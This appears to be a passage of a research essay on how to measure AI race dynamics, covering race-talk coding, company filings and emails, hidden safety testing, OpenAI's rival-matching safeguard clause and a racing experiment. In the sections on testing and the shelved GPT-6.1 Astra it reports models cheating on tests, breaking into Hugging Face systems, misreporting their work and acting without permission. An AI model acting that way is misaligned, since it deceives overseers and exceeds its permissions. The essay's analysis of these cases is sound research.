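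| Search rule | Found, of the 8 competitive passages | Found by mistake, of the other 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Arms race" | 0 | 0 |
| One of nine terms listed in *Contending Frames*, within 20 characters of "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | 0 | 0 |
| One of the nine terms, anywhere in the passage | 4 | 0 |
| The nine terms plus "compete", "ahead", "outpacing" and "leadership" | 8 | 0 |
| All of these plus "war" | 8 | 1 |

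Ten passages picked as illustrations can't show how often each rule fails, but the same problem appears in the full data. CSET's readers found the competition frame in 6.5 per cent of a sample of 9,984 AI articles from the same news database, almost five times the share the keyword search found. The two samples cover different dates and possibly different outlets, which may explain some of the gap.

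A broader list isn't necessarily better for studying races. One of the eight competitive passages describes a contest in which robots drove cars and climbed out of them, and the readers marked it because it contains the word "competition". Another is about carmakers hiring engineers in Silicon Valley. Neither describes anything like the races in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Even with the phrase "arms race", a researcher has to decide which uses to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the phrase for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, but accept that an arms race in military uses of AI is possible. A researcher interested in general AI would want to leave out articles about drones.

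Translators' choices can also change the results of a word count. The Chinese word 竞赛 (*jingsai*) means a race in the phrase for "arms race" and a contest in the phrase for a school mathematics competition. 安全 (*anquan*) can mean safety or security. Suppose a Chinese strategy uses 安全 100 times, and one translator writes "safety" 60 times while another writes it 30 times, both using "security" for the rest. A researcher who measures concern for safety by counting the English word will get twice as high a figure from the first translation. Working from the Chinese text avoids this discrepancy, but the researcher then has to decide what each use means.

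### Language models as coders

Language models can now apply a written definition to every text in a corpus, so researchers no longer need long phrase lists. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested the models on concepts from 14 published studies in political science. Thirteen models and the three researchers coded the same texts by the same rules. The researchers' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models were divided over the same texts as the researchers.

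Clearer instructions made more difference than the choice of coder. In one study of references to an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers rewrote the rules to include explicit guidance on mixed cases. "Race talk" seems to need similar guidance. Human and machine coders alike would probably split on whether a minister who promises "leadership in AI" is describing a race. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that research on metaphors in AI policy has no consistent definitions.

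Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts stay ambiguous. Suppose that out of 1,000 speeches, 60 clearly contain race talk and another 100 could go either way. The share is between 6 and 16 per cent. If 80 of 1,000 speeches clearly contain race talk the next year and 100 are again ambiguous, the range is 8 to 18 per cent, and the researcher can't be sure that race talk increased.

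High agreement would not settle whether the measure is right, either. Every coder might correctly apply a rule that counts robot contests.

### What official documents say about AI

Newspapers choose which of officials' words to report and emphasize, so some researchers go directly to government texts. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window through each corpus and recorded which words appeared together more often than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means no association and 1 means two words always appear together.

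| Corpus | Word most strongly associated with safety | Strength | Windows containing that word | Of those, windows that also contain safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 0.52 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 14 |
| China (安全) | stability (稳定) | 0.24 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

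The last two columns make the American result look fragile. A word that occurs once falls inside 15 overlapping windows, so "robustness" and the second-ranked word, "reliability", each seem to have occurred only once in the American corpus, close to "safety". The Chinese result appears to rest on about nine uses of "stability". Only the European result rests on many mentions.

If a study of the safety response finds that an American document mentions safety less often than a Chinese one, the difference may come from the meaning of 安全, which covers both "safety" and "security", rather than from the pressure of a race.

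The study provides less evidence about racing itself. Guo and Zhang argue that the three powers govern different objects, which undermines explanations based on rivalry. But their corpus consists mainly of laws, executive orders and governance plans, which set out rules for AI systems. A government could race for the best chips and models while writing rules about something else.

In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) applied narrative analysis to government documents and strategy papers from the same three powers, reading them closely for how each government portrays itself, its rivals and its aims. They conclude that the narratives strengthen expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China. The EU appears more as a bystander that hopes to lead on norms and standards.

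Governments may also compete over AI partly for status. Status is relative, so one country's gain is another's loss, and seeking it could produce a real race, but for achievements that others can see, as in the American and Soviet space programmes. A secret lead would be of little use to a government that wanted status, but a government that wanted a military advantage might prefer one. Either government could publish a strategy that promises world leadership by a certain year, so the promise alone does not show which motive is behind it.

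### Why different speakers say the same thing

Strategy papers and speeches about winning take little effort to produce, so they are cheap talk. Several kinds of speaker have a reason to say their country must not fall behind.

| Speaker | What the statement could bring | When it should be most common | What happens if the rival stumbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that wants subsidies or lighter rules | money, fewer obligations | before votes and hearings | the firm keeps its pace and finds another argument |
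| Official who wants a budget | more staff and funds | before budget decisions | the official asks for the same amount |
| Sincere racer | perhaps nothing | after a rival advances, in private as well as in public | the racer slows down |

How much a statement helps a listener judge whether the speaker is racing depends on how often those who are not racing say the same thing. Suppose 30 per cent of developers are racing, and nine in ten of them warn about falling behind. If no other developer gives this warning, it proves that the speaker is racing. If three in ten of the others also give it, the probability that a developer who gives the warning is racing is 56 per cent. If nine in ten of the others do, the probability is 30 per cent, the same as before the warning.

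Critics argue that race talk mostly serves the people who use it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes American officials and AI companies using national security to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has similarly argued that the industry benefits from race talk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, called the supposed race to a decisive advantage "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper.

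*International AI Narratives Research* examined 300,000 words of talk about AI and found that industry speakers consistently described AI development as a journey that is also a race, while academics and advocates switched between many images. Either a coordinated lobbying campaign or a shared belief among executives that they are in a race would produce this pattern.

A self-interested claim can still be true. For example, a company that would profit from looser rules may be right that a rival is close behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who accepts as plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but objects to treating that future as an established fact about the present.

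Race talk can also cause a race that did not exist before. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the dangers of the narrative alongside those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety. The middle row of the table from Choi and colleagues' model, where each firm wants to do whatever its rival does, shows how this could work. If *p* is the probability that the rival launches, a firm does better to launch when its expected payoff from launching (on the left) exceeds its expected payoff from waiting:

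20*p* + 22.5(1 − *p*) > 17.5*p* + 25(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above one half. A speech that raises a firm's estimate of *p* from 40 to 60 per cent is enough to make it launch. If its rival hears the same speech, both launch, and each earns 20 instead of 25. The speech has then come true, whatever the speaker's motive.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no race to general AI was yet under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. If so, a government that starts racing because it thinks a rival already is may provoke that rival to start. These signs are better evidence than speeches because they concern conduct, but they aren't decisive. Racing labs would also hire each other's researchers, and companies can race with private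 money.

### When rivals distrust a warning

Warnings about danger can also be cheap talk. A lab that finds signs of a serious risk may want its rivals to slow down, but a lab that is behind may want the same even if it has found nothing. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

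In one result, labs afraid of losing their position set their risk threshold for acting too high, so even compelling warnings produce no joint response. In another, a lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence undermines trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to check it independently.

The same arithmetic applies to safety warnings as to race talk. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a serious danger exists, and that a lab which finds one always gives a warning. If half of the labs that find nothing would also give a warning, hearing one raises the probability of danger only to 18 per cent. This makes the safety response harder to test, because a lab that carries on after a competitor's warning may be willing to take the risk in order to win or may not believe the warning, and its recorded actions would be the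 same in both cases.

### One company, several audiences

Researchers can address the problem of cheap talk by comparing what a company tells audiences with different interests. A lab that claims to be falling behind may win sympathy from legislators, but it will worry investors. If it tells both groups the same thing, the claim is harder to explain as lobbying. The legal consequences of a false statement also vary with the audience.

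| Where the company speaks | Cost of a false statement | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | mostly reputation | whatever suits the current controversy |
| Earnings call | investors can sue over deliberate falsehoods, but the law protects most forecasts | spending is necessary and will pay off |
| Filing for a share offering | investors can sue over false or missing facts without proving intent | everything that could go wrong |
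| Internal message | staff may waste effort on the wrong priority | urgency |

Earnings calls are useful because executives have to explain large spending. On Alphabet's call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. A company racing its rivals would reason like that, but so would a company with no serious rivals that expected strong demand and had to order data centres years ahead. Earnings calls also cover only listed companies.

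Anthropic's filing for its share offering in October 2026 is one of the first documents in which a leading American developer described its competition under this kind of legal liability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

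A company can be held liable for leaving a risk out of a filing but hardly ever for including one, so lawyers include everything. The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is therefore a poor measure of how worried the company is. The section also focuses on what matters to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about risks to everyone else.

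The business plan is more informative about racing than the list of risks. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Anthropic told investors that its prospects depend on its speed relative to its competitors, which is what payoff rivalry and the speed response would lead us to expect. However, such a claim would also help persuade investors to pay for that speed.

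Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would adopt its other proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did. That matches Amodei's public statement in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined, which counts against the suspicion that he was telling the public one thing and investors another. But the match is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because the same position pleases both members of the public who want Anthropic to be willing to slow down and investors who don't want it to do so alone.

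Statements are most credible when they hurt the speaker's standing with their audience. OpenAI's code red memo comes closer to this than most statements, because in it the company told staff that their own projects would be delayed.

### Messages that courts disclose

Lawsuits have made public some older internal messages, which their writers did not expect outsiders to read. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI revealed an email that Sam Altman sent him in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant beside Google and its laboratory DeepMind.

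These emails bear directly on racing. In his, Altman expresses a belief that it matters who wins, which is the main ingredient of Armstrong and colleagues' model, and he wrote it before there was any product or share price he could have been promoting. The email is some of the better evidence that fear of a rival helped to create a leading developer, but it does not show that the fear later changed a release date or shortened a safety test.

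Private messages can also be written to persuade their recipients. Altman was proposing a project to Musk, who was wealthy and already alarmed about Google, so he had a reason to mention Google whether or not it was his own main concern. Musk was arguing for a change in how OpenAI was run and funded.

Disclosed messages are also not a fair sample. Lawyers ask for documents that bear on the dispute, withhold confidential legal advice and file the messages that help their side. The dispute between Musk and OpenAI was about the founders' intentions and the company's change of structure, so messages about motives and money were much more likely to become exhibits than messages about a testing schedule. OpenAI itself published Musk's 2018 email in its defence.

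Suppose OpenAI's leaders wrote 1,000 emails about strategy, and 50 of them mentioned a rival. If lawyers file 20 of the emails and 10 of them mention a rival, a researcher who codes the exhibits will find race talk in 50 per cent, ten times the true share of 5 per cent. Staff who have seen their colleagues' emails in court may also write more carefully afterwards, so race talk could seem to decline only because staff write less of it down.

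A researcher can still learn something by asking for a whole series of documents, such as every weekly update from one manager over two years, rather than a selection. A court can order a company to produce such a series, but the public usually sees only the parts the lawyers use.

### From words to spending and releases

Researchers can find out whether talk of a race reveals anything about conduct only by comparing it with what the speaker does next. Neither CSET's two studies nor the two comparisons of official documents did this. They measured only words, so their conclusions about competition rest on the assumption that words reflect intentions.

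The evidence on individual decisions is limited. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Altman kept his promise to speed up releases after DeepSeek R1. OpenAI did sacrifice progress on other projects when it issued the code red memo, but this is a single case.

A researcher could run a larger test by coding how often executives mention competitors' AI progress on earnings calls, then checking whether their companies go on to spend more on data centres. Even a strong correlation would not establish that competition caused the spending. Suppose a board approves a bigger budget in January because customers want more computing power. In February, the chief executive defends it to investors by pointing to what rivals are spending, and the company spends the money in June. The talk about rivals would predict the spending even though rivals did not cause it.

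Large technology companies usually tell investors how much they plan to spend over the coming year, so a researcher can check whether executives' talk of a race predicts spending beyond that plan. If it predicts only the spending already announced, the talk is probably a justification for a decision already made. If spending rises above the plan after executives begin to mention a rival, and the rival's progress came as a surprise, the talk is better evidence of a reaction to the rival.

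Even so, the sample would be small. Five large companies reporting quarterly provide 200 observations in a decade, and in most quarters all five are reacting to much the same news about chips and demand.

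## Safety testing that outsiders cannot see

Large technology companies tell investors how much they plan to spend on data centres, but AI developers seldom disclose how much time or money they spend on safety testing. This makes the safety response the hardest of the four race hypotheses to test. Outsiders know when a company launched a model and what it chose to publish about its tests, but they rarely learn which tests it skipped, shortened or failed.

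| What the company did | What outsiders see |
|---|---|
| Ran every planned test, and the model passed | a launch and a report |
| Dropped a test to launch sooner | a launch and a report without that test |
| Found a problem and fixed it | a launch, possibly a late one, and a report |
| Found a problem and shelved the model | usually nothing |

Nobody outside the company has the list of planned tests, so a report that omits one can look complete. Published reports also leave out shelved models, which hides differences in how strictly labs test. If one lab tests strictly and shelves three of its ten models, while another tests loosely and releases all ten, both labs' reports will describe only models that passed. Researchers have no equivalent of the quality scores for protein structures, so they rely on indirect measures.

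### Days instead of months

The best-known evidence on testing times is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for o3. People involved said that tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Swan's opinion piece, *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, adds that the newspaper had eight sources and that only some of the o3 testers had less than a week.

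This is unusually direct evidence for the safety response, because people close to the work said rivalry was the reason for the hurry. But Swan quotes one o3 tester who said that OpenAI wanted the model out faster because there was more demand for it. Demand would give a company a reason to hurry even if it had no rivals.

The comparison also sets the whole testing period for GPT-4 against the shortest access that anyone had to o3. The evaluation group METR had three weeks with o3 and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further capabilities or risks. Even two complete testing periods would be hard to compare, because their length depends on whether teams test in turn or at the same time. If five teams each need four weeks, the same amount of work takes 20 weeks in turn but only four weeks if they all test at once.

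METR tested an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released, and a former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical". If they were, testing the earlier one is a sensible way to avoid delaying a launch. Outsiders can't check whether they were, because they never had access to both versions.

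Outside testers were still complaining in July 2026, when some said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now had days instead of weeks for testing. Axios blames the pace of development and the rising cost of computing. Testers often share a single connection with a usage limit, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing they can do. A tester limited to 1,000 questions a day can ask 14,000 in two weeks, while one limited to 5,000 a day can ask 35,000 in one week. Models have also begun to recognise tests and cheat on them, which makes each day of testing less informative.

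Outside testers depend on companies for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." This gives the people best placed to report shorter tests a reason not to, so public complaints may understate the problem.

EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, a page on a machine-written wiki, makes the much broader claim that competition has shortened safety evaluations at the major labs by 40 to 60 per cent since 2023, an estimate it attributes to the research organisation RAND. The page presents this as independent support for its own table, in which several kinds of testing shrank by 68 to 87 per cent. But the two ranges don't overlap, and the table's stated source is an existing page on the same wiki. The table also miscalculates a fall from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks as 68–70 per cent, when a fall from 12 to 4 is 67 per cent and one from 16 to 6 is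 63 per cent. The estimate should carry no weight until someone produces a RAND publication that contains it.

### Why a careful company might test for less time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in the same month as the Financial Times report, gives the company's own account of faster testing. The framework sets out how OpenAI handles models that could help cause severe harm, such as attacks with biological weapons. According to the framework, OpenAI can now release better models more often because advances in reasoning bring new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". OpenAI therefore wanted tests that could keep up.

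Under the framework, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts or a laboratory experiment. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most launches need few new ones.

More frequent releases can shorten each test without reducing total testing time. If a lab that releases one model a year and tests it for 24 weeks switches to releasing four and testing each for six, it does the same amount of testing. Six weeks may be enough if each model is a smaller advance on the one before. A researcher who measured only testing time per release would report a fall of 75 per cent.

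Testing can also begin earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, similarly says in the July Axios report that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, long before any customer uses it. If a lab moves tests into the training period, the time between the end of training and the launch will shrink, which would look just like hurrying to answer a rival.

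Testing can itself be dangerous, which gives companies another reason to limit it. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab that postponed some tests until it could contain its models better would be acting cautiously, but outsiders might see only that it had done fewer tests.

Rivalry may still be the original cause of the shorter tests, because a lab may have automated its tests when rivals forced it to release more often. Controlling for automation would then remove part of the effect under study. It also matters whether automated tests find as much as experts do. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, and a record of how often the two disagree would be far more informative than the number of days spent testing.

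Money and computing power may be better measures of effort than time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A company that cut two weeks of testing but took on that much overhead could be putting more effort into safety overall. With regular figures from several developers, researchers could compare their efforts, though companies may count the same work differently.

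### Reports, indexes and audits

Most leading developers publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. A researcher can easily record whether a report exists and how late it was. In spring 2025, according to Swan, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, Meta's report on Llama 4 was vague, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 3. OpenAI did not publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not "cutting edge".

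These facts show when companies publish, which is only loosely related to when they test. Google could have finished its tests before launch and written them up afterwards. A report published on time can still describe rushed tests or contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra came out at launch, on 3 September. Nineteen days later, the company corrected some of the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, according to its list of changes to the model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026). After such changes, a researcher who collects reports years later may not be reading what the company published at launch.

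The rules on which models need testing can also affect the count. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they are unexpectedly more capable. If a company under pressure switched from large releases to small updates, a smaller share of its launches would come with a full report, even if it followed the same rules throughout.

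Indexes combine many such facts into a score. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores developers on what they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades them on safety more broadly. A disclosure score can rank companies in the wrong order for a study of safety effort, because a lab that tests for two weeks and describes everything will score higher than one that tests for ten weeks and publishes nothing. An index may also change its questions between editions, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become less open. An edition that covers a whole year can't show whether a company changed its conduct after a particular rival's launch.

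Audits of voluntary commitments compare what companies promised with what they can be shown to have done. The Longterm Wiki, another machine-written site, gives second-hand figures from an audit of 16 companies. The average score was 62 per cent for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and 17 per cent for protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting weights. These scores illustrate a general problem with such audits, since a company that scores zero may have poor security or may be withholding details of good security to avoid helping thieves.

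Counting safety policies is even simpler. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by 2025. The count shows which companies have made promises, and the content of those promises may provide some evidence about racing.

### Permission to match a rival

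Under its framework, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Finally, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety," it must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

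Swan describes the clause as allowing OpenAI to release a critically dangerous model if a rival has released a similar one, but leaves out these conditions. They matter because if two companies both followed the clause, only the more careful one could ever use it, so they could not push each other's safety standards down step by step.

The clause could still permit a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60 per cent. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could lower its own rate to any level above 60 per cent. The capable developer with the weakest safeguards would then set the minimum for every developer with a similar policy.

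This clause would make OpenAI's precautions depend on what a rival does, which looks like a written version of the safety response, but a company could use it without fear of losing the race. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI's strictest safeguards may inconvenience its customers and prevent little harm. A developer that cared only about reducing harm might relax them, and so might one worried about its market share.

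The duty to announce any change gives researchers a dated event to look for. If they find no announcement, OpenAI may never have relaxed its safeguards for this reason, or it may have taken rivals into account in another way. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce that judgement separately.

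Written policies also change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may have changed since April 2025. The 2025 version told OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it after slowing the launch to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. A researcher checking whether OpenAI followed its own rules would need to know which version applied on each day. A company might rewrite its rules because it has learned something or because the old ones have become inconvenient, and the new text alone may not show the reason.

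### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what people want.

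Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models instead.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of the safety response, in which competition makes developers release whatever they have. OpenAI had a more capable model almost ready and gave up the launch. That sacrifice makes the decision more credible than mere statements about caution.

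The case doesn't show that OpenAI's standards were independent of its rivals. Suppose that without competition the company would shelve any model that deceived users in more than 2 per cent of tests, and that competition has raised this limit to 5 per cent. If GPT-6.1 Astra deceived them in 8 per cent, OpenAI would shelve it under either limit, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the limit had changed. A model that scored between the two limits would be more informative, but OpenAI would have released it, and outsiders wouldn't know that it exceeded the original limit.

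OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Customers are unlikely to want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. After the Hugging Face breach, another accident would have been more embarrassing. A developer that did not value safety for its own sake might have made the same choice.

OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal broke the story, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company may have been about to announce it anyway, but a developer that drops an unannounced model has no obvious need to tell anyone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the slowdown of GPT-6 Astra that August perhaps the first *public* example of a leading lab slowing a model over cybersecurity. The qualifier "public" is apt because labs may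 have slowed earlier models without disclosing it.

The number of similar decisions that remain unknown depends on how often they leak. If each decision to shelve a model had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, and developers had made 21 such decisions, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of hearing about one or none. If the chance of becoming public were one in two, seven decisions would give about the same 6 per cent. A single known case is therefore compatible with anything from one to perhaps 20 shelved models.

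Developers have reasons both to publicize a shelved model and to keep it secret. A developer that announces the decision looks responsible, but it also reveals to investors and competitors that its latest training run produced a deceptive system. Skipped tests, by contrast, usually become public through unhappy staff or testers. Counting the known examples of caution and haste would therefore mostly measure which kind of story reaches journalists.

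Even a visible delay may not be the company's own choice, as with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI staggered at the American government's request.

### How little incomplete records can show

Researchers can work out how much the missing information matters by calculating *worst-case bounds*, the lowest and highest values the true answer could take. They assume first that every unknown case went one way, then that every one went the other.

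A researcher might compare ten releases before a rival shock with ten after it to see whether the share of fully tested models fell. Only some of these releases are documented, meaning that public records show whether the company completed its tests.

| | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 10 | 10 |
| Documented, fully tested | 5 | 2 |
| Documented, not fully tested | 1 | 2 |
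| Undocumented | 4 | 6 |
| Lowest possible share fully tested | 50% | 20% |
| Highest possible share fully tested | 90% | 80% |

Among documented releases, the share that the company fully tested fell from five in six to two in four, or from 83 to 50 per cent, a drop of 33 percentage points. The change across all releases also depends on the undocumented models, four before the shock and six after it. If the company fully tested all four and none of the six, the true share fell from 90 to 20 per cent, a drop of 70 points. If it fully tested none of the four and all six, the share rose from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain of 30 points. The true change could lie anywhere between −70 and +30 points, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the share rose or fell.

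A larger sample would not narrow the bounds if the same proportions of releases were undocumented. With 1,000 releases in each period, the bounds would still be −70 and +30. They are 100 points apart because 40 per cent of the earlier releases and 60 per cent of the later ones are undocumented, and only better records can narrow that gap.

The range narrows if undocumented models are assumed to be no more likely to be fully tested than documented ones from the same period. One reason to assume this is that companies may be more willing to publish when they have thorough tests to describe. The true share was then between 50 and 83 per cent before the shock and between 20 and 50 per cent after it. The change lies between −63 points and zero, so the share cannot have increased. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which would fail if companies wrote detailed reports mainly about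 their riskiest models, which they had the least time to test, and published nothing about minor updates that they had tested fully.

Finding the missing records of the later releases would be safer. If the researcher learned that the company had fully tested two of the six, the true share after the shock would be 40 per cent. Testing would then certainly have fallen, by at least 10 points, even if the company had fully tested none of the four earlier releases that were still undocumented. This would not establish that the rival shock caused the fall.

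### Disclosure laws and outside auditors

New laws should narrow such gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers send safety reports on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office, but researchers can't freely consult those reports.

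OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models that it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. It might not cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release.

Voluntary reports are a biased sample partly because companies choose whether to publish them. Compulsory reports remove that choice, but they help much less with comparisons over time. If every later release in the example were documented and the earlier records stayed as they are, the bounds would still be 40 points apart. The law also applies to many developers at once, so it acts as a common shock. If testing appeared to improve in 2026, developers might be testing more or reporting tests they had always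 done.

Governments already hold some of the missing information. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, but has mostly shared its results with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. If it published only the dates on which it received each model and finished testing it, researchers could check whether it had less time with models after rivals' launches, without seeing any dangerous findings.

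Outside auditors with access to a company's internal records could note which tests the company planned when it began training a model, and later compare the plan with the tests it completed. Researchers could then see whether companies cut planned tests after a rival's launch. Auditors could also publish how many models each company had shelved over safety, without naming the models.

Companies might not agree to this. Outside testers already depend on developers to volunteer access before a launch, as Axios points out, and an auditor paid by a developer would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with it.

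## A laboratory experiment on racing and risk

Outsiders can't see which safety tests a developer skips, but in a laboratory experiment a researcher can record every choice players make between speed and safety. The researcher also sets the rules, so outside events such as a new chip or a scheduled launch can't make players look as if they are racing. Economists have long used experiments to study patent races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) adds a choice about safety to such a race.

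### Five rounds of the game

Participants played online in pairs, each representing a company in a technological race. In each round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe, and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent did.

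The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps then won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Losers kept their round earnings and faced no setback.

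Here is an invented game that ends after five rounds:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units. With a cap of 60 per cent and three Unsafe choices out of five, A has a 36 per cent chance of losing it all, so A's expected payoff is 69.4. B gets 6.6. If B had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the players would have tied, and B's expected payoff would have been 37.1.

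### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. This stops researchers from presenting whatever they find as what they set out to test. Their main prediction was that players would choose Unsafe less often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, but from the second round on, players chose it 56 per cent of the time under both. The sample was large enough to make a big effect unlikely. The data are consistent with a true difference of up to roughly six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more after allowing for paired players' influence on each other.

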